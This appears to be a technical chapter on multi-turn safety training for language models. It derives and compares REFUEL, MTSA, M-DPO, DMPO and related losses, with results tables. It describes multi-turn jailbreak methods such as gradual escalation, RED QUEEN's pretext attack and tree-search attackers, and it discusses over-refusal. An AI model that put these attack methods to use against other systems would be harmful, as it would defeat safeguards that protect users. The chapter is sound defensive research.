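The comparison policy starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from the same history. To see why, suppose the bookshop assistant has given away most of the ending by turn 4. Comparing two continuations from that point would show only which one does less further damage. Both continuations usually lose to a fresh conversation, so their values are low, and the model learns to avoid this history.

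During training, the comparison policy is the current policy itself, an arrangement called self-play. The model holds two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates which one a judge would prefer. In round $k$, the update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)^{\alpha\eta_k}\;\pi_k(a\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta_k}\;e^{\,\eta_k Q(h,a)}.$$

The first two factors blend the reference policy with the current one, and the third gives more weight to replies that lead to more wins. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the step size $\eta_k$ shrinks each round.

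Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the penalties count. For conversations of $T$ turns, the remaining distance satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\frac{32\,T\,Q_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2(k+1)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium and $Q_{\max}$ bounds the size of the Q-values. Twice as many rounds roughly halve the bound. The proof assumes exact Q-values and a separate entry for every possible history and reply, which no language model has. In the experiments, a second network estimated the values, and the researchers left out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. Even a true equilibrium would be only as safe as the judge's preferences, since a harm the judge overlooks costs the policy nothing.

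### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

In the main experiment, Education Dialogue, a model plays a teacher who must explain a topic to a simulated student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons and supplied the preferences. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred one method's lessons to another's, with 1,000 comparisons per figure.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
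|---|---|---|
| MTPO over fine-tuning alone | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93.1% or 95.1% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |

The second row has two figures for the larger model because the two methods' published win rates add up to more than 100%. All the MTPO results come from a variant in which the competing conversations use a blend of the current and reference policies. Shani and colleagues think the blend helps because it makes the two conversations differ more.

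One of the weaker methods in these experiments used RLHF with labels that compared two replies to the same history after the conversation had continued from each reply to its end. According to a smaller judge model, it did no better than RLHF with labels for the replies alone, winning 48.5% of their direct comparisons. MTPO beat it 60.4% of the time. One explanation Shani and colleagues offer is that the labels reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation, so they become biased as training changes the policy. Comparing replies by how their conversations end may therefore help little if the developer never generates new endings.

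In the second experiment, Car Dealer, a model sells a car to a simulated customer and is scored by the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the price averaged 58.4, and MTPO, which was trained only on which of two sales was better, averaged 57.1. When training instead relied on models fitted to preference data, multi-turn RLHF with a reward model averaged 53.2 and MTPO with a preference model averaged 58.6. The 95% intervals were at most 0.3 either way, so these gaps are unlikely to be chance. RLHF's lower score is surprising because the preferences in this experiment came from the Bradley-Terry formula, as RLHF assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalize better than a reward model.

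### Deriving REFUEL's loss

MTPO needs a second network, called a critic, to estimate values during training, and that takes a lot of memory when both networks are language models. Later in 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"), which replaces the critic with rollouts.

In each round, REFUEL starts from the current policy $\pi_k$ and looks for a policy that leads to better endings without moving too far. For a history $h$, it maximizes

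$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective with the Q-value in place of the reward, the previous round's policy in place of a permanent reference policy, and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The best policy therefore has the same form as before:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid h)\,e^{\,\eta Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)}}{Z(h)}.$$

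Taking logarithms and solving for the Q-value gives

$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)=\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)}+\log Z(h)\right].$$

As in DPO, the normalizer $Z(h)$ depends only on the history, so subtracting the same equation for a second reply $a'$ removes it:

$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)-Q^{\pi_k}(h,a')=\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a'\mid h)}{\pi_k(a'\mid h)}\right].$$

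The left side is still unknown, but rollouts can estimate it. The model continues the conversation once from each reply, and a reward model gives the two completed conversations the scores $R$ and $R'$. Each score equals the corresponding Q-value on average. REFUEL therefore trains the new policy $\pi$ to minimize

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid h)}{\pi_k(a'\mid h)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2.$$

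Suppose two replies to the same history lead to final scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and $\eta=1$. The difference is 0.7, so the loss is zero when the odds of the better reply over the worse one have risen by a factor of $e^{0.7}\approx2$. If the model was equally likely to give either reply, it should now give the better one twice as often as the worse one. If it was ten times as likely to give the worse one, it should now be five times as likely. With $\eta=2$, the factor would be about 4.

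REFUEL's loss is lowest when training has raised the relative odds by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens. If training raises the relative odds by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, REFUEL's loss is $(1.5-0.7)^2=0.64$, and the next step lowers them. But the loss constrains only the odds of one reply relative to the other, so both can still become less likely than a third reply.

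Squared error also deals sensibly with the luck in single rollouts, because predicting the average minimizes it. The two replies in the earlier example lead to safe endings 80% and 50% of the time. If a safe ending scores 1 and any other ending scores 0, their scores differ by 0.3 on average, which is the difference between the two Q-values. In practice, the same history rarely occurs twice, so the averaging has to happen across similar histories.

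### How much the histories matter

To collect one training example, the model talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends. The program then picks a turn at random, resets the conversation to that point, has the model write a different reply, and continues the conversation to the end. A five-turn conversation with a reset at turn 3 takes eight model replies, five in the first version and three in the second. After each round of training, the updated model generates a new set of conversations.

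Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way for two rounds, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. They also trained it with REBEL, an earlier method that uses the same squared loss, on recorded histories, on the last turn only, or both. GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the original Llama-3-8B in 500 test dialogues. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

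| Histories before the trained reply | Turn trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Mean of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model's own | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model's own (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Using the model's own histories and training on any turn each added almost three points to the mean, and together they added about five. With 500 dialogues, a three-point difference could be chance, but the combined gain is more convincing. The gain comes late in the conversation, and REFUEL does worse than the simplest method in turn 1. This pattern is encouraging for defending against gradual escalation, where the harm also comes late, but the judge assessed only general quality.

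A second test used questions fixed in advance, as many safety datasets do. On the same kind of dialogue, REFUEL beat the original model in 79.6% of comparisons, and last-turn training on the model's own histories did so in 73.4%. Training on any turn of recorded histories made the model worse than the original, which it beat in only 34.4% of comparisons. The same training on recorded histories reached 78.6% on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations, so it doesn't always make the model worse. Scripted user messages can therefore still be useful in training, but letting the model write all the replies between them is safer.

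Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data covers, if the regression is accurate. The data covers a policy if the model in training sometimes reaches the histories that policy would reach and sometimes gives the replies that policy would give. This condition can easily fail in safety training. If the bookshop assistant never refuses at turn 5, both replies in every pair give the ending away, so their scores are nearly equal and the assistant learns almost nothing from them.

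### MTSA, the same regression for safety

Guo and colleagues adapted REFUEL to safety in MTSA, which alternates between training a prober and training the target model. In the first round, the target's own samples lack refusals, so safe rewrites of its harmful replies supply them, and the scores of the two continuations serve as $R$ and $R'$. In later rounds, the target's own samples vary enough to provide the pairs. Each of the three rounds uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, with up to five turns of probing.

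Anyone implementing MTSA should use the loss from Gao and colleagues. The version that Guo and colleagues print squares only the difference between the two final scores instead of the whole expression. Minimizing this version would make the first reply in each pair less and less likely relative to the second, even if the first was the safe one. It is presumably a misprint, because they describe bringing the policy's implied reward close to the future reward, as the correct loss does.

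The scale of the scores can also determine whether the loss changes the model's behavior. When Ma and colleagues retrained MTSA on Qwen3-8B, they first normalized the score differences, which gave the log-ratio term a target of about 1. Training reached this target, but the model behaved as it had before. With the original scale, the target was about 350, and safety improved. MTSA ended up safer than DPO on Qwen3-8B but only matched it on Llama-3.1-8B.

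A likely reason is that a rewritten refusal starts out extremely improbable. A target of 1 multiplies its odds relative to the harmful reply by only 2.7, which has no noticeable effect if the harmful reply was a billion times more likely. A developer should therefore check how often the model refuses after a short training run, since a low loss may only mean that the target was too small.

### MTSA's results on two older models

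Guo and colleagues tested MTSA on Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two models from 2023 that are far behind current ones, so newer models may not improve by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of attacks or questions that led to a harmful reply. The attacks come from the final version of MTSA's own prober. CoSafe is a set of multi-turn questions whose harmful part refers back to earlier turns, and BeaverTails contains single questions.

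| Model | Rounds of training | MTSA's prober | CoSafe | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 74.5 | 41.2 | 24.5 |
| | 1 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| | 2 | 30.5 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| | 3 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50.5 | 39.4 | 21.5 |
| | 1 | 32.0 | 25.8 | 15.5 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 13.4 |
| | 3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.4 |

Safety improved in every round on every test, but the first round accounted for almost two-thirds of the total reduction against the prober on Zephyr and 70% on Llama-2. A developer with limited compute would therefore get most of the benefit from one round. General ability barely changed. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Zephyr went from 6.76 to 6.78 and Llama-2 from 5.64 to 5.57.

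MART, an earlier method, also alternates between attack and defence but works on single turns. After three rounds, the prober succeeded 48.5% of the time against Zephyr and 36.5% against Llama-2. This comparison favours MTSA because its models had trained on conversations with earlier versions of the same prober.

The initial and final attack success rates would both be higher under a stricter safety standard. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A 4 means the reply contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't fully give the user what they wanted. Some of the improvement could therefore come from replies that went from 5 to 4, which most developers would still consider failures. The test used only 200 requests, so the final rates are uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

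Attacks from outside the training loop provide better evidence. Guo and colleagues tested two of them, only on Zephyr. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of the attack from *RED QUEEN* fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. These reductions of 71% and 66% are about the same as the 68% against MTSA's own prober, so the improvement wasn't specific to that prober. The two attacks may not have been entirely new to the model, however. The prober's four starting styles summarize existing multi-turn attacks, and the paper cites these two just before describing the styles.

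The evidence on whether MTSA makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests is contradictory. Guo and colleagues write that the refusal rate on such requests rose by 5.62%, but their results table shows over-refusal on XSTest falling from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama-2. The two results may come from different sets of requests.

The paper also estimates that MTSA uses 2,158 tokens (1,176 for training and 982 for generating the continuations), compared with 1,792 for training only on the last turn. That is an increase of 20.4%, but the paper gives 16.96%, apparently because it divides the extra tokens by MTSA's total instead of the last-turn total. Generating a token usually takes less compute than training on one, so the real difference in compute could be smaller. But the estimate leaves out the training of the prober, which may take as much compute as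 training the target because the two models are the same size.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses: the attacks can't go far beyond the hand-written templates that started the process, the safety benchmarks are static, and generating conversations during training is slow. The static benchmarks are a particularly important weakness for gradual escalation.

### GRPO over several turns

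GRPO needs neither a critic nor a second reply to the same history. In the multi-turn version that *SaFeR-Steer* uses, the model holds $K$ conversations from the same opening, each conversation gets one score $R^{(k)}$, and its advantage is the difference from the group's average:

$$A^{(k)}=R^{(k)}-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R^{(j)}.$$

The training loss then applies this advantage to every reply in the conversation:

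$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A^{(k)}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\log\pi\big(a_t^{(k)}\mid h_t^{(k)}\big)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

*SaFeR-Steer* uses groups of five conversations. Suppose five conversations with the bookshop assistant score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting the average, 0.6, gives advantages of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Training then makes every reply in the first conversation more likely and every reply in the last less likely, including any good replies in the last. Unlike standard GRPO, *SaFeR-Steer* doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so a group with nearly equal scores produces only a small update.

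GRPO's comparison is less controlled than REFUEL's, because its conversations can differ from the first reply onwards, while two REFUEL conversations are identical up to the reply being compared. A GRPO conversation may score well because its simulated user happened to apply less pressure. Larger groups make the average more reliable, but each conversation's score still depends partly on luck.

### Masking the user's text

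A transcript contains text from two parties, but training should change only the model's side. The reason follows from the probability of a whole conversation. Given the opening message, its logarithm is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P(u_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The first sum covers the model's replies and the second covers the user's messages. Changing the model's parameters changes its replies, but doesn't change how a given user would respond to them. The second sum therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.

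Reinforcement learning should train the model only on the tokens it wrote, but the software stores the conversation as one long sequence of tokens, and a language model can assign a probability to all of them. Developers therefore attach a mask, with a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for every token from the user. The loss counts only the tokens marked 1. Without the mask, rewarding a conversation in which the assistant resisted an attack would also make the model more likely to write the attacker's messages.

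Masked text still affects learning because it remains in the history. The model learns how to reply to the user's messages even though it doesn't learn to produce them. The same applies to any of the model's own replies that a developer masks. Ma and colleagues, for example, mask all but the last.

Ma and colleagues also tried masking the last reply on Llama-3.1-8B, so that training applied only to the lines in which the model assesses the user's intent and decides whether to comply. The model became more robust to attacks, with moderately more over-refusal and no change in the quality of its answers. Training only the text that comes before the reply can therefore change what a model does, provided the reply follows from that text.

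### Scripted and adaptive users in training

Ma and colleagues replay scripted user messages, and the model writes new replies between them. The conversation history therefore includes the model's own replies, but the user never reacts to them. If the model changes the subject at turn 3, the scripted user continues as though the model had answered, so the model gets no practice with a user who tries another approach.

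In *SaFeR-Steer*, a language model called the tutor scores each reply and rewrites the next scripted user message in response. Without this adaptation, the 3B model's safety result fell from 55.5% to 51.1% and its helpfulness result from 70.2% to 64.0%. Adapting the user's messages therefore seems to help, and the larger effect on helpfulness suggests that it also keeps the conversations coherent. But the tutor is both attacker and judge, so if it doesn't recognize some kind of harm, it is unlikely to steer the conversation towards it or to lower the score when it appears.

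The two methods also differ in the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its reference policy. *SaFeR-Steer* uses 0.1, while Ma and colleagues use 0.001. Neither paper compares different weights, so a developer has to tune the weight and check its effect on general ability and over-refusal.

Generating the conversations accounts for a large part of the computation. Ma and colleagues' method uses 16 rollouts of up to seven turns, so it can require 112 replies for each training prompt, and the update uses only the 16 final ones. *SaFeR-Steer* trains on every reply, but its 2,000 training conversations average about seven turns, so five rollouts of each produce roughly 73,000 replies, and the tutor has to score them all. A fixed set of preference pairs avoids most of this computation, but its conversation histories become less like the model's own as training proceeds.

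## Direct preference optimization over several turns

DPO does not require generating new conversations during training. But its derivation requires both replies to answer the same prompt, and two conversations that begin alike usually have different histories by the second turn. Developers can either extend DPO to whole conversations, which involves an approximation whenever the user is unpredictable, or apply the original loss to pairs of replies from within a conversation. The extensions come from work on mathematics and agents, while safety researchers have mostly used the original loss.

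### What cancels between two conversations

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derived a conversation-level loss for models that solve problems by writing code and reading its output. Their objective is that of RLHF, with a score $R(C)$ for the completed conversation and a KL penalty at every turn. Let $V(h_t)$ be the best result the model can expect from history $h_t$, after subtracting the penalties still to come, and let $Q^*(h_t,a_t)$ be the best result it can expect once it has given reply $a_t$. At each turn, the best policy again tilts the reference policy towards replies with high values:

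$$\pi^*(a\mid h_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\,e^{\,[Q^*(h_t,a)-V(h_t)]/\beta}.$$

Here $V(h_t)$ takes the place of $\beta\log Z(x)$ in DPO. Let $d_t=\log\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)$. Taking logarithms then gives $\beta d_t=Q^*(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$.

After the last reply, $Q^*$ is simply the score $R(C)$. After any earlier reply, it is the average of $V(h_{t+1})$ over everything the user might say next. The user's actual message can leave the model better or worse off than that average, and $s_{t+1}$ stands for the difference. Adding up the turns gives

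$$R(C)=V(h_1)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t+\sum_{t=2}^{T}s_t.$$

Two conversations with the same opening have the same $V(h_1)$, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. The $s_t$ terms generally remain, because they depend on what the user happened to say in each conversation. Leaving them out gives the loss that Xiong and colleagues call M-DPO, with $w$ for the preferred conversation, $l$ for the rejected one, and the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$:

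$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}d_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}d_t^{\,l}\right]\right)\right].$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the preferred conversation's sum from the rejected one's, which would train the model towards the worse conversation, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

### When the loss is exact

The loss is exact if the history fully determines the next message, because every $s_t$ is then zero. This holds for a code interpreter that always returns the same output for the same program, and for a scripted user if each opening message has only one script. It doesn't hold for a person or a language model that samples its messages, and Xiong and colleagues state that their loss is biased in such conversations.

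The bias can favour risky replies. Suppose one reply by the bookshop assistant leads to a score of 10 in 60% of conversations and 0 in the other 40%, depending only on what the customer says next. A more cautious reply always leads to a score of 7. The cautious reply is better on average, by 7 to 6. But a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula prefers the risky conversation about 57% of the time, because the judge usually prefers a 10 to a 7. Conversation-level DPO would therefore make the risky reply more likely, and a larger dataset wouldn't correct the mistake. REFUEL's squared loss avoids this problem because it fits the average difference in scores.

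Xiong and colleagues also show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the sum of the omitted terms is no larger than four times the square root of the total variance that the user's messages introduce. The approximation is therefore better for short conversations and predictable users. For future work, they suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and using it to correct each comparison, but this would bring back many of the reinforcement learning components that DPO was meant to avoid.

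### Masking the user's messages

Conversation-level DPO needs a mask over the user's text, just as reinforcement learning does. Without one, the model can lower the loss by getting better at predicting the user's messages in the preferred conversation, without improving its own replies.

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect by comparing M-DPO with ordinary DPO, which also counted the interpreter's output towards the loss, on the same kind of conversations. They made the same comparison for M-KTO, which needs no pairs. It uses individual conversations labelled good or bad, and trains the model to move $\beta\sum d_t$ above a common baseline for the good ones and below it for the bad ones. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH.

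| Model | Before preference training | DPO, no mask | M-DPO | KTO, no mask | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 61.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 61.9 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. One reason may be that faulty code produces long, strange error messages, and learning to predict them interferes with learning to reason.

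M-KTO is convenient for safety data because judges often label conversations individually. But without a second conversation from the same opening, $V(h_1)$ does not cancel, and the common baseline does not account for some openings being much harder to handle than others.

The M-DPO results also depend on updating the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues trained for three rounds and replaced the reference policy with the latest model after each one. When they kept the original reference policy throughout, Gemma-1.1-7B reached 64.0% instead of 67.6%. But updating the reference policy lets the model drift further from where it started, and they note that a stronger penalty helps preserve abilities outside the training domain. This is a reason to test general ability and over-refusal after every round of safety training.

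### Conversations of different lengths

A longer conversation contributes more terms to the sum, so training can lower the loss without teaching the model which conversation is safer. Suppose the model wrote 500 tokens in the preferred conversation and 2,000 in the rejected one. If training makes every token about 1% less likely, the two sums are about −5 and −20. The difference is 15, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss is as low as if the model had learned the preference well, but the model has only become less likely to write either conversation.

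This shortcut is a particular risk in safety data because refusals are usually short. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained models for role-played negotiations and other social tasks, varying the number of turns in the preferred and rejected stretches of conversation. When the rejected stretch was longer (three turns against one, or five against three), training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. When the preferred stretch was longer, training didn't collapse, but the results were worse than with equal lengths.

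### DMPO's weights

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tried to remove the effect of length in the derivation itself. Their method, DMPO, was first built for agents that shop on a simulated website or carry out tasks in text-based worlds. Instead of penalizing changes in how the model replies to each history, it penalizes changes in how often the model reaches each combination of history and reply. Reinforcement learning researchers call this frequency the state-action occupancy measure, written here as $\mu(h,a)$. Later turns count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per turn. With $r(h,a)$ for the reward at one turn, the best solution has the form

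$$\mu^*(h,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mu_{\text{ref}}(h,a)\,e^{\,r(h,a)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is now a single constant, because it normalizes over all histories and replies together. But every turn contributes its own copy of $\beta\log Z$, so the copies cancel only if both conversations have the same number of turns. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's sum by the total of its discount factors, which leaves one copy on each side. The resulting loss is M-DPO with a weight on each turn:

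$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\phi(t,T_w)\,d_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\phi(t,T_l)\,d_t^{\,l}\right]\right)\right],$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{\,T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{\,T}}.$$

The weights fall from turn to turn because an early reply affects the probability of every later history. In a five-turn conversation with $\gamma=0.5$, they are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Even with $\gamma=0.99$, they are 1, 0.80, 0.59, 0.39 and 0.20, so the first reply counts five times as much as the last. These weights are a poor fit for gradual escalation, where the harm usually comes at the end.

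The weights also correct for length less than the derivation suggests. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights in a ten-turn conversation add up to 1.8 times those in a five-turn one, only slightly less than the factor of 2 in M-DPO. With $\gamma=0.5$ the factor is only 1.08, but the last reply then has almost no effect on the loss. The correction also counts turns rather than tokens, so it doesn't adjust for long replies.

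Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is an approximation in general. A model can't freely set how often each history occurs, since it reaches a history at turn 3 only through turn 2 and the user's response. Ma, Kong and colleagues also object that the derivation counts the discount twice and introduces the division by length without a rigorous proof.

DMPO's experimental gains are modest. With noisy training data, it scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two models, but never by more than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one comparison it scored 0.041 lower. With cleaner data, it beat ETO, a method that applies DPO to whole agent trajectories, by 0.003 to 0.039. Its advantage was clearest when the rejected trajectories were long and noisy. As these got longer, DPO's results worsened rapidly, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. The best $\gamma$ was small for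 noisy data and large for clean data. Agent developers still use DMPO. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, uses it to train agents that work in the command line.

### Comparing only part of a conversation

Ma, Kong and colleagues avoid both the length problem and much of the user's unpredictability by comparing shorter stretches of conversation. GPT-4o finds a turn where the model could have done better, and the model generates five continuations from just before that turn. The best continuation becomes the preferred side if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o selects the part of it that made the difference, usually three turns, and the method takes a stretch of the same length from the original conversation. It then applies the M-DPO loss to these two stretches alone.

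Both stretches start from the same history, so the value of that history cancels, just as $V(h_1)$ does for whole conversations. Three turns contain only two further user messages, so fewer random terms remain. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 10, that a version of Llama-3.1-8B received for reaching the assigned social goal.

| What the loss compares | Partner is the same model | Partner is GPT-4o |
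|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One reply on each side | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Three turns on each side | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Five turns on each side | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Stretch selected by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Whole conversations, equal weights (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Whole conversations, DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |

In dialogue, DMPO did no better than the equally weighted sum, despite its more careful derivation. Comparing a few turns did better than comparing single replies or whole conversations, although each figure comes from one test run. This advantage may not carry over to safety, because a negotiator needs several good moves in a row, while a single refusal can be enough to prevent harm.

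For tool-using agents, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, match similar steps in a successful and an unsuccessful trajectory and apply a DPO comparison to each match. This gives the model more detailed feedback than giving every step in a trajectory the same label. But the matched steps follow similar, not identical, histories, so their normalizers cancel only approximately. A developer using this method for safety would have to make sure that the matched histories don't differ in a detail that makes a request harmful.

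### One example under three losses

Suppose two conversations with the bookshop assistant are identical until its third reply. The customer has just asked which characters appear in the last chapter. In the preferred conversation, the assistant offers the characters from the first half instead and never reveals the ending. In the rejected conversation, it names the characters in the last chapter, then reveals the ending in turn 5. The table shows how each loss uses the assistant's replies. All the customer's messages are masked.

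| Turn | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | M-DPO | DMPO weight, $\gamma=0.5$ | Shared-history pair at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the author | The same | Cancels | 1.00, cancels | Context only |
| 2 | Lists the main characters | The same | Cancels | 0.48, cancels | Context only |
| 3 | Offers characters from the first half | Names those in the last chapter | Trains both | 0.23 | Trains both |
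| 4 | Describes the mood at the start | Describes the mood near the end | Trains both | 0.10 | Not used |
| 5 | Writes a summary without the ending | Writes a summary with the ending | Trains both | 0.03 | Not used |

M-DPO makes the tokens of the last three preferred replies more likely and those of the last three rejected replies less likely. It weights them all equally, so it discourages the description of the mood as strongly as the summary that gives the ending away. DMPO trains the same tokens but gives the third reply seven times the weight of the fifth. Training on the shared-history pair adjusts the likelihood of only the tokens in the two turn 3 replies. This is ordinary DPO with a long prompt, so the normalizer cancels exactly, however unpredictable the customer is.

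However, this shared-history pair doesn't directly train the assistant on turn 5. A developer can't pair the two fifth replies, because they follow different histories, but can keep the rejected conversation through the customer's fifth message and write a safe reply to it. DPO then trains only on the tokens of that new reply and of the summary with the ending. The label doesn't depend on what the customer happens to say afterwards either.

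### Red Queen Guard

*RED QUEEN* is an early test of this approach in safety training. Its dataset, Red Queen Guard, contains 11,200 such pairs. In the attack, the user claims to be worried about someone else's harmful plan and asks for help under the pretext of preventing it. The researchers combined 40 scripted scenarios with 14 categories of harm and took 20 successful attacks from each combination. They trained three models with ordinary DPO and tested them on 5,539 other conversations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

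| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.2 | 0.1 |

Only the largest model reached the final rate of below 1% given in the paper's abstract. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the smallest model lost 1.8 points and the 70B model gained 1.9.

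These results show that DPO can almost eliminate one familiar pattern of attack. They provide little evidence about other attacks, because the test conversations used the same scenarios as the training data and differed only in the details. A model could do well on this test by learning to refuse whenever a user reports someone else's plan. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models would still help a teacher or parent with a genuine concern, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

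Mixing in 11,500 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data made the defence much weaker, and the 70B model's attack success rate fell only to 26.0%. The researchers suggest that the added data follows no consistent safety standard, because it reflects the intuitions of individual workers, and that its aims conflict with those of their own pairs. A developer who combines datasets should therefore test each one separately as well as the mixture.

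The 405B model had also written the preferred replies, so it was the only one of the three that learned from its own refusals. That may help explain why it improved most. Ma, Kong and colleagues found a similar advantage to training on a model's own output in social dialogue. GPT-4-turbo's preferred conversations scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the model's own. The model being trained assigned GPT-4-turbo's replies a much lower probability than the rejected ones, so DPO had a larger gap in probability to close.

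### Adding pairs from earlier turns with MUSE-D

Red Queen Guard trains only the reply in which the attack succeeds. MUSE-D, the defence in *MUSE*, also trains some earlier replies. For a history $h$, a safe reply $a^{+}$ and the original reply $a^{-}$, its loss is again ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MUSE-D}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^{+}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^{-}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid h)}\right)\right].$$

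The way histories are chosen is new. An automated attacker explores many possible conversations using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different next messages and returns more often to those that have worked. For each message, the program counts the simulated conversations that pass through it, $N$, and the number of those in which the attack succeeds, $S$. If $S/N$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the model's reply at that point becomes the rejected reply in a pair, even if it isn't harmful in itself. For example, if 20 simulated conversations include the question about the last chapter and the model gives the ending away in 12 of them, the ratio is 0.6.

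The paper sets $\tau$ to 5, which can't be right because the ratio in this formula never exceeds 1, so no earlier turn would qualify. The number may belong to the judge's 10-point safety scale, on which any reply below 5 counts as a successful attack. A developer has to choose a new threshold and check which turns it selects.

The pairs at the end of a successful attack teach the model to refuse a direct question after a misleading conversation, because the program sends the original harmful question outright after each turn and judges the answer. In the bookshop example, it would discuss the characters for a while and then ask how the novel ends. A direct question is easier to recognize as harmful than a request that never states its aim. The pairs from earlier turns partly make up for this.

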